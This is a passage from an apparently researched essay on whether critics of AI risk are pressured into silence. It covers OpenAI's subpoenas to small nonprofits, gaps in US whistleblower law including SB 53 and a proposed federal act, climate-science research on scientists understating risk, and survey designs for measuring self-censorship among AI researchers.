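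The explanation is reasonable for part of what OpenAI asked Encode. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, is very critical of the company but confirms that Encode had filed a court brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. The subpoena asked whether Musk had helped to found Encode and what contact Encode had had with him and Mark Zuckerberg. Any company in a lawsuit might want to know that. Calvin said there were no documents on these matters.

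Kwon's explanation is weaker for the other demands. Calvin wrote that OpenAI had also asked for all his private communications about SB 53, a request that is hard to connect with a dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The Midas Project, another small group, said it had never talked to Musk or taken his money and would have told OpenAI so "if you asked a single time", according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. It had also said publicly that Musk's AI company was run worse than OpenAI.

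A subpoena can hurt a small organisation even if it has nothing to hide, because legal bills are hardest to pay for those with the least money. The head of the Midas Project said that insurers had refused to cover the group after reading about the case, and suggested that making a group uninsurable is one way to limit what it can say.

However, the recipients spoke out. Calvin waited about two months to publish his full account, until the governor had signed SB 53, and said he had not wanted to distract people from the bill. The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation, which had also received a subpoena, complained to reporters. Anyone who said less because of the subpoenas probably worked at another organisation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the things that have unsettled nonprofit leaders,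 but that does not show that those leaders kept quiet.

The evidence partly supports the charge. The subpoenas were real and burdensome, but OpenAI's motive is disputed and nobody has shown that criticism declined.

### Whistleblower law in late 2026

American law still gives little protection to an employee who thinks an AI system is dangerous. No single federal law protects all whistleblowers. One statute covers people who reveal a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they work for the government. In private companies, the law mostly protects people who report specific kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, say nearly all state laws are just as narrow, though New York's is an exception.

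They give the attack on Hugging Face as an example. If an OpenAI employee had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her, because she would have been predicting an accident rather than reporting a crime.

California's SB 53 protects some people who report a danger, but only if the danger involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer's warning that an AI agent will shut down a hospital's computers and cause $200 million in damage could fall short of both thresholds. Winshell also reported that late amendments had reduced the number of people the law covers and weakened safeguards that critics had asked for.

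Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would use the "substantial and specific" standard, so an employee who reasonably believed there was a serious danger could report it without identifying a law her company had broken. The company could not force her into private arbitration. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill would also cover former employees and independent contractors, and give people six years to file a claim.

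In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to add nearly the same text to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the act in the Senate by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that fails if a single senator objects. The act was still pending in early November.

The act would not pay whistleblowers, unlike the scheme for people who report securities fraud. An employee in the AI industry may have millions of dollars in shares. Protection from dismissal would help someone who wants to stay, but it may not persuade her to report a problem if she expects to become rich by saying nothing.

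Another bill could change whistleblower protections in California. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a House package that began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that would override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. The office of one of its sponsors said that this would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. The draft had its own whistleblower protections, so employees in California might end up with better or worse protection than SB 53 gives them, depending on a text that the House had not voted on.

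The gap in the law is well documented. Although it is not itself a punishment, it makes employers' threats more credible and leaves employees unsure what would happen to them if they spoke out.

### Holding back without a threat

People can also censor themselves. Research on climate scientists is a useful comparison, because their opponents have called them alarmists for decades, much as cautious AI experts are called "doomers".

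Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, disputed the accusation that climate scientists exaggerate. They argued that climate scientists had underestimated at least some important features of global warming, particularly in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and had overestimated others less often. Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Their cases include forecasts of Arctic ozone loss and of the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

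Some researchers suggest that experts' caution comes partly from the habits that make someone a good scientist, such as restraint, scepticism and a dislike of emotional language. A researcher who wants more proof for dramatic results than for dull ones will understate the dramatic ones, even if her job is secure and her colleagues are kind. This isn't suppression, because nobody has punished her, but the public may still end up misinformed.

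Other climate scientists doubt the theory. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate researchers, was "unconvinced" and argued that the examples showed scientists preferring what they can calculate to what they can only describe. If nobody can model the collapse of an ice sheet well, scientists may leave it out of a forecast for that reason alone. The blog also argued that anyone with an exciting story about doom can use the theory to dismiss scientists who disagree.

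That danger is at least as great with AI. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone could decide that every calm researcher is hiding her real opinion, and then nothing those researchers said would count as evidence against that belief. A bad forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster was holding back, either. Steven Pinker badly underestimated language models, and there is no sign that he secretly expected them to succeed.

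In *Seepage* (2015), Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues studied a different pressure on climate scientists. They argued that climate change deniers' talking points had seeped into the scientists' own language, even though the scientists knew the arguments were false and were rebutting them. Their example is the "hiatus", a period after 1998 when the planet's surface seemed to warm more slowly. Contrarians said that global warming had stopped. Scientists disagreed, but many adopted the term and wrote papers to explain the hiatus, which made it sound more significant than it was.

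Lewandowsky and colleagues name three psychological causes. One is *stereotype threat*, the fear of confirming a bad image of one's group. A scientist who has often heard her colleagues called alarmists may choose milder words. Another is the *third-person effect*, the belief that propaganda influences other people more than oneself. A scientist might then make concessions to a false argument because she thinks the public believes it.

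*Pluralistic ignorance* happens when people misjudge what others think because many of them keep quiet. For example, 60 of the 100 researchers at an AI company might want it to slow down. Five say so regardless of what others do, but the other 55 will speak only after 20 colleagues have. Those 55 therefore stay silent, and all 100 researchers believe that hardly anyone wants the company to slow down, though a majority does.

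Some scientists recognised themselves in the paper. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University said the results "strike a chord with me", according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*. The same page responds to a long critique by Richard Betts, who leads research on climate impacts at Britain's Met Office. It is difficult to show that contrarians caused the interest in the slowdown, because scientists had their own reasons to study it. Anyone who wants to forecast the next ten years has to understand why some decades warm less than others. One would have to know how many papers scientists would have written about the slowdown without the contrarians.

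Climate scientists also faced more overt pressure. Lewandowsky told Inside Climate News, for *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*, that hate mail was common, and so were complaints to their institutions. Complaining to someone's employer is closer to suppression than insulting them is, because it is an attempt to get them punished.

### Do AI researchers hold back?

Some people say they hold back their views on AI, including those who signed the "Right to Warn" letter. The anonymous commenter on Cremer's post used a pseudonym out of fear for their career, by their own account. Jacob Coxon claims that executives sound calmer in public than in private. This testimony shows that some people hold back, but it doesn't show how many.

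People on both sides of the debate may also feel pressure to keep quiet. An employee at an AI company may hesitate to say that its product is dangerous, and an employee at a nonprofit whose donors fear extinction may hesitate to say that the danger is exaggerated. People who assume that everyone keeping quiet agrees with them can easily believe they belong to a silent majority.

Anonymous surveys avoid part of the problem because nobody can punish the respondents. But the AI Impacts results can't be compared directly with what AI researchers say in public, because the people who give interviews are not a random sample of the field. A better study would collect two estimates from each researcher, one anonymous and one under their own name, and compare them.

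Researchers could also use a *list experiment*, a method for asking about things people don't like to admit. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and one more, such as "I have made AI sound less dangerous in public than I think it is." Nobody reveals which statements are true, but the averages give away the share who agree with the added one. If the average is 2.0 in one group and 2.3 in the other, then

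2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3,

so about 30% have played the danger down. With 1,000 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way. A third group should see "more dangerous" in place of "less dangerous", since people who fear extinction have colleagues and donors to please as well.
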